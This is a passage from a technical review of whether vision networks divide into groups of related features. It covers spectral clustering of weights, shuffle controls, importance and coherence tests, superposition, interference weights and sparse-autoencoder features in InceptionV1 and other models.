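The last objection is that each neuron, or each chosen set of neurons, gets its own factors. The high-frequency factor of the high-low frequency detectors need not match any factor of the curve detectors, even though both draw on conv2d2. Researchers have to translate the factors back into channels before they can combine the results to describe the whole layer.

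## Can a whole network be divided into groups from its weights, and do the groups mean anything?

The SVD of |W| covers one pair of layers, and one-sided NMF explains a few chosen channels, so neither divides all the channels in a network into groups. Network science has methods for this, and Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, proposed applying such methods to trained neural networks. They worked with deep belief networks, an older type that learns without labels. Filan and colleagues used one method, spectral clustering, to ask whether image classifiers divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

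### From weights to a graph

In Filan and colleagues' graph, every channel in the hidden convolutional layers is a node. Edges join only channels in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the pair's entry in |W|. The graph excludes the input image and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

Let A[i, j] be the weight of the edge between channels i and j, or zero if there is none. A channel's degree, d[i], is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its channels' degrees. Let cut(X) be the total weight of the edges between group X and the rest of the network. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

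n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + ... + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, so a low n-cut means the groups connect mostly within themselves. In the earlier table of four input and four output channels, the colour group has a volume of 8.0 and a cut of 1.2, so its share is 0.15. The black-and-white group has a volume of 6.4 and the same cut, so its share is 0.19. The n-cut is their sum, 0.34.

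The n-cut would be much higher if the connections were unrelated to the groups. With 12 groups of equal volume, 11/12 of each group's strength would then lead to the other 11 groups, and these shares would add up to an n-cut of 11. With two such groups, the n-cut would be 1, compared with 0.34 in the example. Dividing an n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of strength that leaves a group. The untrained small convolutional networks of Filan and colleagues, which have three layers of 64 channels, scored between 10.90 and 10.95.

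### Finding the groups

Spectral clustering looks for a division with a low n-cut without trying every possibility. It starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is a table with the channels' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised Laplacian is D⁻¹L. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number u[i] to every channel, and the matching eigenvalue is

λ = Σ A[i, j] · (u[i] − u[j])² / Σ d[i] · u[i]²,

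where the upper sum counts each edge once. The eigenvalue is small only if strongly connected channels have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector can give every channel the same number. If the network has well-separated groups, the next few eigenvectors are nearly constant within each group and change from one group to another.

Filan and colleagues take the 12 eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each channel 12 coordinates, and use k-means to sort the channels into 12 groups. For a graph with only two layers, this amounts to the normalised SVD that Zha and colleagues used for documents and words, with a singular value of σ corresponding to an eigenvalue of 1 − σ. The Laplacian extends this method to any number of layers.

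Filan and colleagues chose 12 as the number of groups. On fully connected networks, they got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with 2 groups no network did better than chance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes choosing the number from the weights by sorting the eigenvalues and finding the largest gap between neighbours. For example, four separate groups would produce four eigenvalues near 0 and a jump to the fifth. A clear gap would also be some evidence that the groups are real.

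### How depth lowers the score

A deep network can score low when its groups are just blocks of successive layers, because edges join only adjacent layers. A block of two or more layers contains all the edges between its layers. A single layer is a poor group because all its edges lead to other layers.

Suppose a network has 13 layers, with the same total connection strength between each neighbouring pair and otherwise random connections. Dividing it into six blocks, five with two layers each and a middle one with three, gives an n-cut of 2.5. Each further random split of a block adds 1, so six more splits produce 12 groups and an n-cut of 8.5, well below 11, even though the network contains no families of features. The version of VGG-16 that Filan and colleagues trained has 13 convolutional layers, and its n-cuts before training were between 8.45 and 8.63.

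An n-cut therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a similar network that has no groups. Filan and colleagues make such networks by shuffling the weights between each pair of adjacent layers, then cluster them in the same way. Shuffling keeps the number of layers and the set of weights between each pair, so cutting a shuffled network into blocks lowers its n-cut as much as it does for the real one. Any remaining difference in n-cut comes from which channels connect to which.

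### ImageNet classifiers against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues applied this test to six classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with 100 shuffles for each.

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
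| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% | 0.02 |

All six networks beat at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. The lowest p that 100 shuffles can give is 0.01, because the calculation counts the trained network as one of 101 networks.

The p-values show that the groups are unlikely to be an accident, but they don't measure how well separated the groups are. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of a group's connection strength leaves it on average, against 34.9% in the shuffles. This small difference amounts to dozens of standard deviations only because the shuffles hardly differ from one another. ResNet-18 has the largest reduction, from 71% in the shuffles to 66%, but that is only about two standard deviations.

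Inception-V3's low score is also misleading on its own. Filan and colleagues call the network quite clusterable in an absolute sense and attribute this to its modular architecture. Shuffled versions of the network score almost as low, so the low score comes almost entirely from properties they share with the trained network, such as depth.

Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers up to the ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". For these six networks, that description is more accurate about how consistent the result is than about how large it is. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a precursor to that study, more cautiously describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

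### Networks that don't beat chance

Smaller convolutional networks mostly failed the test. Filan and colleagues trained 80 of them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). To prevent overfitting, they used dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights, or nothing. They also trained networks with and without pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. Only 13 of the 80 networks beat all 50 of their shuffles, and 10 of those 13 were unpruned networks with the L2 penalty.

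The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 did no better overall, with 10 of 50 beating all their shuffles. Nine of these came from the two settings that combined dropout with pruning, where the difference was large. With pruning and dropout alone, the mean n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the shuffles. Pruning is not standard practice, although Filan and colleagues note that dropout is.

In many of the failures, the trained network scored far worse than its shuffles. VGGs trained with neither pruning nor any protection against overfitting had a mean n-cut of 8.19, while their shuffles averaged 3.82. This may be a weakness of the control. Suppose two layers of three channels have only three non-zero weights between them. If all three come from the same input channel, they connect four channels, and the best division of those four into three groups has an n-cut of 2.5. A shuffle might place the same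 weights on three separate pairs of channels, which gives three isolated groups and an n-cut of 0.

A network that concentrates its large weights on a few channels can look less clusterable than chance, because shuffling its weights breaks up that concentration. Filan and colleagues had a related problem with fully connected networks trained with the L2 penalty. Some had an n-cut near zero because small sets of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks. A control that preserved each channel's total strength would show how many of the failures are real.

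Dropping the signs may also hide groups. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes small recurrent networks that developed two groups of neurons as they learned to pick the stronger of two noisy signals. The weights were mostly excitatory within each group and mostly inhibitory between them. This division is clear in the signed weights, but it disappears in a graph of absolute weights if the inhibition between the groups is as strong as the excitation within them.

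### When do groups form?

Fully connected networks passed the test much more reliably. Filan and colleagues trained 40 of them on digits or clothing without a weight penalty, and every one divided into groups more cleanly than all 50 versions with its weights shuffled. The researchers used networks of this kind to find out where the groups come from.

Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels could not learn the labels, and their n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks. After pruning, none of 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, with means of 8.75 and 9.15 respectively. The groups therefore seem to form as a network learns, even if it learns only arbitrary labels.

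Filan and colleagues also suspected that groups arise when parts of a network can work independently. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same and the network had to identify that digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could read each digit separately before combining the results. Without pruning, all five networks trained on the sums divided into groups better than copies with shuffled weights, compared with two of the five trained on matching digits.

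A similar test on convolutional networks, with the two pictures in different input channels, gave a weaker effect. Without pruning, 4 of 10 networks trained on sums had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, and none of the 10 trained on matching pictures did. Contrary to another prediction, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines did not have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind alone.

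### Testing what the groups do

A group can have a better n-cut than chance without having a recognisable function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the function of the groups. They used 32 groups for ImageNet classifiers and 16 for smaller networks, and split any group that spanned several layers into one part per layer. They compared each part with 19 random sets of channels of the same size from the same layer, so groups that only divided the network by depth could not produce a positive result.

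Their first measure, importance, is how much the network's accuracy drops when they set all weights into and out of a group to zero. If the group performs a necessary task that no other channels perform, removing it should lower accuracy more than removing a random set of channels.

The second is coherence. To measure it, they use feature visualisation to create an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the channels' activations before the ReLU, so the sign doesn't matter, as in |W|. One image can strongly affect many channels at once if they detect related things, but otherwise affecting some channels more means affecting others less.

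To combine the results for a network, Hod and colleagues rank each group against its random counterparts and convert the rank into a percentile p, with low values for the most important or coherent groups. They then compute

F = −(1/n) · Σ ln p,

where n is the number of groups. Chance gives about 0.98. If every group beat all 19 of its counterparts, F would be 3.69.

Because F gives extra weight to the best groups, they also report an average effect. For a group with score x, this is 2x/(x + μ), where μ is the mean score of its random counterparts. It equals 1 when there is no difference. The table gives their results for ImageNet classifiers. A dash means they report no result for that test.

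| Network | Basis for grouping | Clustered | Importance: F | Importance: effect | Coherence: F | Coherence: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | weights | whole network | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16 | weights | layer by layer | 2.15 | 1.17 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| VGG-16 | activations | whole network | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-16 | activations | layer by layer | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
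| VGG-19 | weights | whole network | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| VGG-19 | weights | layer by layer | – | – | 2.23 | 1.10 |
| VGG-19 | activations | whole network | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| VGG-19 | activations | layer by layer | – | – | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | weights | whole network | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | weights | layer by layer | 1.29 | 0.97 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | activations | whole network | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |
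| ResNet-18 | activations | layer by layer | 1.31 | 0.98 | – | – |

Every F in the table is significantly above chance, but the average effects vary. In VGG-16, an effect of 1.21 means that removing a typical weight-based group lowers accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random set. In ResNet-18, the typical group is slightly less important than a random one, even though F is high.

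The two results are compatible. If half the groups in a network ranked above all their random counterparts and the other half ranked below all of theirs, F would be 1.86, even though their average rank would be no better than chance. So the clustering of ResNet-18 seems to produce some unusually important groups along with many unimportant ones.

The groups do not correspond to object classes. Hod and colleagues tested whether removing a group hurts some classes much more than others. In VGG-16, it hurt classes more evenly than removing a random set did, with effects between 0.79 and 0.88. They also tested whether the network responds to a group's visualisation with a confident answer, and found no significant result in the ImageNet classifiers. If the groups have a common theme, it is more likely a visual property that many classes share.

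The random sets match the groups in size and layer but not in connection strength. A set of channels with large weights could have larger activations, and removing it could do more damage, even if the channels were unrelated. Matching the random sets for total connection strength would rule out this explanation.

Stronger evidence comes from a task where the expected groups are known. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks to add two digits shown side by side, then clustered the neurons in the first layer. Almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image. No comparable check exists for the early layers of ImageNet classifiers, so we don't know whether any groups found there match the colour and black-and-white families. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and say it can't identify what a group does.

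### Weights or activations?

The activation-based groups in the table come from a graph with different edges. Hod and colleagues ran validation images through the network and computed the rank correlation between each pair of channels' activations. They used the squared correlation as the edge weight. Any two channels can have an edge in this graph, even if they are many layers apart.

They found no clear difference in F between the two kinds of grouping, which surprised them because the weights contain no information about particular images. In VGG-16, the weight-based groups have larger effects on accuracy. But in the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, the activation-based groups are much more coherent, with effects of 1.33 and 1.38, compared with 0.87 and 1.01 for the weight-based groups.

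Activation-based groups should do better on this test because they contain channels that respond to the same images, and the coherence score measures whether one image can excite all the channels in a group. The test is more independent of how weight-based groups are formed, so their coherence in VGG-16 and VGG-19 is better evidence that connections reflect function than the same score would be for activation-based groups.

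Redundancy is another possible explanation, since near-copies of one detector would have similar weights and a high coherence score. Hod and colleagues give two arguments against it. First, clustering by activations should find copies better than clustering by weights, but it did not reliably produce better groups. Second, they trained VGGs without dropout or the L2 penalty, which should reduce the number of copies, and report that the groups in these networks were also important and coherent. However, the published coherence figures for these networks are identical to the importance figures, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the second argument holds only for importance.

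Graphs built from activations also have arbitrary settings. For example, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) applies several grouping methods to activation correlations in language models and keeps only the 20 strongest correlations of each unit. The number of groups per layer ranges from 6 to 87.

### Linking singular vectors across layers

Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, build a graph whose nodes are patterns over many channels instead of single channels. They apply an SVD to the signed weights of each layer. Each term in the decomposition, which they call a spectral neuron, has a pattern v over the layer's input channels and a pattern u over its output channels.

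For fully connected layers, the link between a term in one layer and a term in the next is

link = (Σₖ u[k] · v[k])²,

where u is the output pattern of the first term, v is the input pattern of the second, and k runs over the neurons in between. The link is 1 if the second term reads exactly the pattern that the first one produces, and 0 if the two patterns are at right angles. For example, the patterns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a link of 0.92. In convolutional layers, v has an entry for each kernel position as well as each channel, so the calculation computes a sum for each position and adds up the squares.

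Two unrelated patterns also have a small link by chance, which averages 1/c when there are c channels between them. For large fully connected layers, c times the link approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal (bell-curve) variable. With 512 neurons, about 5% of random links exceed 3.84/512, or 0.0075. For a kernel with K × K positions, the distribution has K² degrees of freedom and a different scale.

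This tests each link without shuffling, but a graph contains many links. For a small digit classifier with 40 neurons in each hidden layer, Meller and Berkouk draw all links above a threshold that 15% of random links would pass. Between two layers with 40 terms each, about 240 of the 1,600 possible links would therefore appear by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single link, because after training the terms with large singular values link strongly to one another while the rest look randomly connected. Removing these other terms changed test accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

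Meller and Berkouk found a chain of strongly linked terms with high singular values running through many successive layers in VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19, all trained on ImageNet. They call it a super-feature. They had to use images to interpret it, and its activity seemed to follow the contours of the main object. They then compared it with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, on 1,000 ImageNet images. In the layers they tested, the term with the highest singular value resembled the filter's output more than the other terms did.

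The chain is a single pathway and does not divide the channels into families. It may also be less specific than its name suggests. Many channels respond more to edges than to blank areas, so a pattern that just added up much of a layer's activity would also follow contours.

### Groups of channels that do nothing

Meller and Berkouk's second finding concerns VGG networks with batch normalisation. In a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, they found strong links between the terms with the lowest singular values in successive layers. These terms have almost no effect on the output. The links between the second and third layers form three clear blocks, and each channel of the second layer belongs to only one block. Two of the blocks have negligible singular values, so removing their channels would not change the network's behaviour.

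Meller and Berkouk suggest that training first connects irrelevant features to one another and then shrinks their weights, or their batch normalisation factors, towards zero. The blocks would then be left over from channels that the network has stopped using. Two of the three groups do nothing, even though this is one of the cleanest groupings found in the weights of a vision model.

The n-cut can have the same problem because it divides each group's cut by its volume. If all the edge weights of an isolated group were a thousand times smaller, this ratio would stay the same. Filan and colleagues leave out channels only when all their weights are zero, so a set of nearly unused channels could still count as a well-separated group. Importance tests like those of Hod and colleagues can catch this, since removing such a group does not reduce accuracy.

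### Functions that share neurons

The clustering methods look for groups of whole channels, but a network may separate functions in other ways. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Its method applies an SVD to the weights of each attention head, a unit that moves information between parts of the image, and describes each singular vector as a combination of a few human concepts. The method needs no images and allows targeted edits, such as suppressing a misleading association. It interprets directions within a head and does not group the model's neurons.

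*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) directly tests whether functions can be separate when neurons are not. It looks for divisions between neurons, between directions after a rotation, and between directions after a more general linear transformation. In one type of small recurrent network trained on several tasks, no division of the neurons made it possible to disrupt one task while sparing another. The score for this separation was 0.00 for neurons, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with the general transformation.

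In vision models, Saha and colleagues separated an image's content from its style, such as texture and colours, although the same neurons contribute to both. They learned the transformation that separates them from pairs of images showing either the same scene in different styles or different scenes in the same style. To test it, they found each image's nearest neighbours in the content directions and in the style directions, and counted how many shared its content or its style.

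A high n-cut is therefore weak evidence that a vision model lacks separate functions. But the method of Saha and colleagues requires a person to choose a distinction first, and it learns from activations on suitable image pairs, so it can't discover unknown families of features from the weights alone. Their vision test is also less direct than removing a group, because it shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that later layers use them separately.

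## Why do the groups become hard to see in later layers?

The clearest groups in the weights of InceptionV1 lie between its first two convolutional layers, and no one seems to have published a similar map of its later layers. Voss, Goh and colleagues could not be sure that what they saw in AlexNet's later branches was more than noise. Olah thinks the likely cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. If so, the groups may still exist among the features, but a table with one row per neuron wouldn't show them.

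### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues give the example of channel 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns, which is evidence against a subtle property that all three share.

If two such polysemantic neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars will also have a profile in |W| somewhere between those of the dog neurons and the car neurons, so an SVD plot will place it between the two groups. A few neurons like this would blur the edges of the groups, and a majority could make the groups merge.

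Even a neuron with one meaning can end up in the wrong group. Mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. The car neuron is therefore strongly connected to some of the same neurons as the dog neurons of mixed4c, and an SVD of |W| might group it with them.

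### How a layer stores more features than it has neurons

In superposition, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a list of amounts with one entry per neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small artificial networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to restore it:

h = Dx, x′ = ReLU(Dᵀh + b).

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h is 1 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so both outputs are correct. But if both features are active with a value of 1, then h is 0 and both outputs are 0 instead of 1.

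Sharing a dimension therefore helps only when the features rarely occur together. In the experiments, networks whose features were always active stored only the most important ones, at most one per dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, arranged first in opposite pairs and then in shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, so that its individual neurons matter. As the features became rarer, the neurons went from holding one feature each to holding several. This may be why later layers have more polysemantic neurons, since they detect things like wheels and dog snouts, which appear in far fewer photographs than edges do. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Superposition also occurs in early layers, as the mixed channel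 44 of conv2d1 shows.

### Olah's conjecture

Olah expects the weights to show how features are organised as long as features connect more closely to related features than to unrelated ones. He argues that superposition would obscure this organisation, because the best way to pack features is to put those that would interfere on different neurons. Related features, such as a dog's snout and its fur, often appear in the same image, so they would often interfere if they shared neurons. Each neuron would then tend to hold unrelated features, and a map of the neurons would lose the grouping. Undoing the superposition should restore the grouping.

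Olah made this informal conjecture in a 2023 note. He describes the note's ideas as extremely speculative and reports no experiment that tests the conjecture.

The toy models support the conjecture only in part. When features tend to occur together, the networks of Elhage and colleagues place their directions at right angles if there is enough room. After a ReLU, neurons have no negative values, and two directions without negative entries can be at right angles only if they share no neurons. Right angles would therefore scatter related features over different neurons, as Olah expects. But when there isn't enough room, the networks place such features as close together as possible. For example, six rare features in three pairs formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Related features would then use the same neurons, and a map over neurons would keep them together.

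*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) argues that closeness can itself be an advantage. Suppose two features are always active together with a value of 1, and a network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. The stored value, h, is then 1.41, and each feature's output is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. Half of each correct output comes from the other feature's interference. The squared weights add up to 1, but they would add up to 2 if each feature had its own dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

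To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of text. When the network had only 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when they added weight decay. If vision models pack their features in the same way, superposition may hide groups less than Olah suggests. But these experiments used text and a network that only has to reproduce its input, so they can't show what happens in the later layers of an image classifier.

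Features of the same family also don't have to occur together. Two curve detectors with opposite orientations belong to one family, but one spot in an image rarely contains both curves. The two features can therefore share a neuron with little interference, and mixed3b has "double curve" neurons that respond to two very different orientations. These neurons may be polysemantic, but they don't blur the boundary between curves and other families, because superposition hides a family only if its neurons also represent features from other families.

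### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how completely the weights between neurons can hide the features. Two successive layers have two neurons each, and each layer holds three features, in directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each feature should feed only its counterpart in the next layer. To connect a feature to its counterpart, we add the outer product of its direction with itself, which is the table of all products d[a] · d[b]. The full weight matrix is the sum of three such tables:

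W = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ.

The weight from neuron 1 to neuron 1 is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.5. The weight from neuron 2 to neuron 2 is 0 + 0.75 + 0.75, also 1.5. The products between different neurons are 0, −0.43 and 0.43, which add up to 0. W is therefore 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the network looks like two separate channels, and the three features aren't visible in W.

A network with just two features, each on its own neuron, could have the same W, so no method that uses only W can tell the two networks apart. The directions of the features have to come from somewhere else, usually the network's activity.

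Once we know the directions, we can compute the virtual weight between two features, which is the connection between them through the model's own weights:

V[i, k] = dᵢᵀ W dₖ.

Here it is 1.5 times the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

| Earlier feature | Later feature 1 | Later feature 2 | Later feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

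The values of 1.5 are the intended connections. The values of −0.75 are interference weights, which exist only because the directions overlap. If only feature 1 is active, a ReLU applied to each later feature removes the two negative values, and the result is correct up to scale. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their counterparts in the later layer each receive 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, half of what they should.

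Taking absolute values, |W|, turns a weight of −0.75 into 0.75. Half of each feature's total connection strength then seems to go to features it isn't supposed to feed. Dropping the signs helped match Gabor filters of opposite sign in the first layer, but here it makes interference look like real connections.

The same thing can happen to whole families of features. Suppose each layer has two dog features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two car features with directions (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each neuron then represents one dog feature and one car feature, the kind of packing that Olah describes. Every feature feeds both features of its own kind in the next layer. Adding up the eight outer products gives a weight matrix W in which every entry is 2, so the weights between neurons show no groups. The virtual weights are 2 within each family and −2 between families, which separates dogs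 from cars. But if we take absolute values, every virtual weight becomes 2 and the families can no longer be told apart.

Setting all negative virtual weights to zero would work in both examples, but not in a real network, where some negative connections are useful. For instance, early curve detectors inhibit later ones of the opposite orientation. The examples also leave out the ReLU on the neurons, which would prevent the neurons from having negative values.

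### Explanations that don't need superposition

Later layers may also look disordered because they contain more kinds of features. The hand-made sorting has two main families in conv2d0 but more than a dozen in mixed3b. Separating 12 equally distinct groups takes 11 contrasts, and a plot of two singular vectors can show at most two of those contrasts. Such a plot would not show most of the families even if every neuron had a single meaning.

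Some evidence of this variety comes from vision transformers, a newer type of image model that divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled about 6,600 learned features by hand, 200 from each layer of three models. The features progressed from colours and lines in early layers to parts of objects and other semantic concepts in later ones. Those in the middle layers were harder to interpret, and some responded to vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, for example.

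The groups may also be hard to see because later features share many of the same inputs. A dog-head detector combines eyes, fur, a snout and a tongue, and a cat-head detector can use some of the same eye and fur features. If most later features draw on several earlier families, their profiles will overlap and the groups won't be sharply divided. Position may also matter more in later layers. The mixed4c car neuron needs windows above wheels, and |W| doesn't record that arrangement.

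These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If superposition is the main obstacle, replacing the neurons with the underlying features should make the groups visible. If later features share most of their inputs, the groups should be just as hard to see in the virtual weights between features.

### Recovering the features and connecting them

Sparse autoencoders are the usual way to look for the underlying features. They take the activity x of a layer's neurons at one image position and compute

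fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ.

The encoder direction eᵢ determines how strongly feature i responds, and the decoder direction dᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that the feature contributes. The list usually contains more features than the layer has neurons. Training reduces both the difference between x and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from a few active features, which researchers hope will match the features that the network itself uses.

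Gorton used twice as many features as neurons for conv2d0, four times as many for the next two layers and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton trained each autoencoder on about 5 billion sets of activations from ImageNet pictures, sampling strong activations more often because most image positions produce only weak ones. Finding such features requires images, so a map built on them is no longer based on the weights alone.

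To connect feature i in one layer with feature k in the next, one combines the first feature's decoder direction, the model's weights and the second feature's encoder direction:

V[i, k] = Σₐ Σ_b dᵢ[a] · W[a, b] · eₖ[b],

where a and b run over the neurons of the two layers. With larger kernels, this gives one number for each offset. The three-feature example is the special case in which each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction.

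Like expanded weights, virtual weights are approximate, because they ignore the ReLU that the next layer applies before the layer's activity reaches the second encoder. If feature i lowers a neuron's sum from 5 to 3, the output falls by 2, but if it lowers the sum from −1 to −3, the output stays at 0. In InceptionV1 branches with a 1×1 bottleneck, the bottleneck's ReLU adds a second source of error.

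Researchers can avoid this problem by studying one input at a time. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds the nonlinear steps fixed at the values they take for a particular prompt, so the resulting connection applies to that prompt and may change with the next. For transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a layer's computation, *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes the effect of one feature on another as the first feature's activation times the product of a decoder and an encoder direction. The activation depends on the input but the product of the directions doesn't, so only that product can go into a map of the whole model.

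Even with perfect features, the virtual weights would include interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) defines interference in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that the connection would have without superposition. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing that weight alone doesn't raise the model's error.

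They then packed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to reproduce a known table of connections with eight separate blocks. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also found in a trained network. Discarding the small weights would therefore remove some real connections and keep some false ones. Because the eight blocks are known, one could use the same toy model to test whether an SVD or spectral clustering still finds groups despite the interference, but the informal note doesn't report doing so.

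Small interference weights can also add up. Suppose a layer of 480 neurons holds 3,840 features in random directions. The cosine between two of these directions has an average absolute value of about 0.036. If a feature's virtual weight to its true partner is 1, the absolute values of its interference weights to the other 3,839 features will sum to about 140. Learned directions aren't random, so this only indicates the possible scale. But it shows why one would have to deal with interference before summing or clustering the absolute values of virtual weights.

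### What recovered features show in InceptionV1

Gorton found features in InceptionV1 that don't correspond to any single neuron. The best-documented ones are curve detectors in mixed3b, where the known family of curve neurons has gaps at some orientations. Gorton tested the learned features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. A map based on neurons would therefore leave out some curve detectors, even though they are one of the network's best-understood families.

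The autoencoders also split neurons with mixed responses. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It seems to combine a general boundary detector with a fur-specific one of the same orientation. Channel 359, a double-curve neuron, contributes mainly to two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger.

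This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses, so any groups found among the features could depend on it too. Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early study and doesn't measure how often the features are cleaner than neurons. Kim and colleagues compared the two in vision transformers, using raters who didn't know which they were judging. The raters found the learned features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

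*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes a later method for looking directly for families. It uses 32 versions of each picture, 16 rotations of the original and 16 of its mirror image. A variant of the sparse autoencoder receives the activity of mixed3b for the original picture only and predicts the activity for all 32 versions. Each feature therefore has a decoder direction with 32 blocks, one for each version, which describe how the layer's activity changes as the pattern turns or flips.

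To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one in every way that corresponds to a rotation or reflection, and keeps the highest cosine similarity with the other:

S[i, j] = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g · dⱼ).

Two curve detectors at different angles become nearly identical under the right rotation. Comparing features under rotation therefore avoids having a family with many orientations look like a ring in the weights rather than a cluster. In a two-dimensional map based on these similarities, the features form distinct clusters that largely match the hand-made families. The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector also matches itself after half a turn.

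A standard sparse autoencoder for mixed3b gave a less clear map, with structure inside families such as curves but no obvious boundaries between families. That map used ordinary cosine similarity without trying the rotations and reflections, so some of the improvement may come from the new measure of similarity rather than from better features. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye and gives no score for how well they match the hand-made families.

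The result makes it more plausible that the families in mixed3b are real, but it doesn't show that they have separate connections, because the method compares responses to transformed images and doesn't use the weights between mixed3b and adjacent layers.

No later study seems to have grouped recovered features in a vision model by their weights, though the search for one was limited. The closest work connects features without sorting them into groups. Bozoukov traced one path through three layers of InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues used gradients to link features in successive layers of vision transformers, and selected those that matter most for a given class. Their small circuits of features reproduced the output of an ImageNet classifier with an average score of 94.1%, compared with 61.4% for circuits of neurons.

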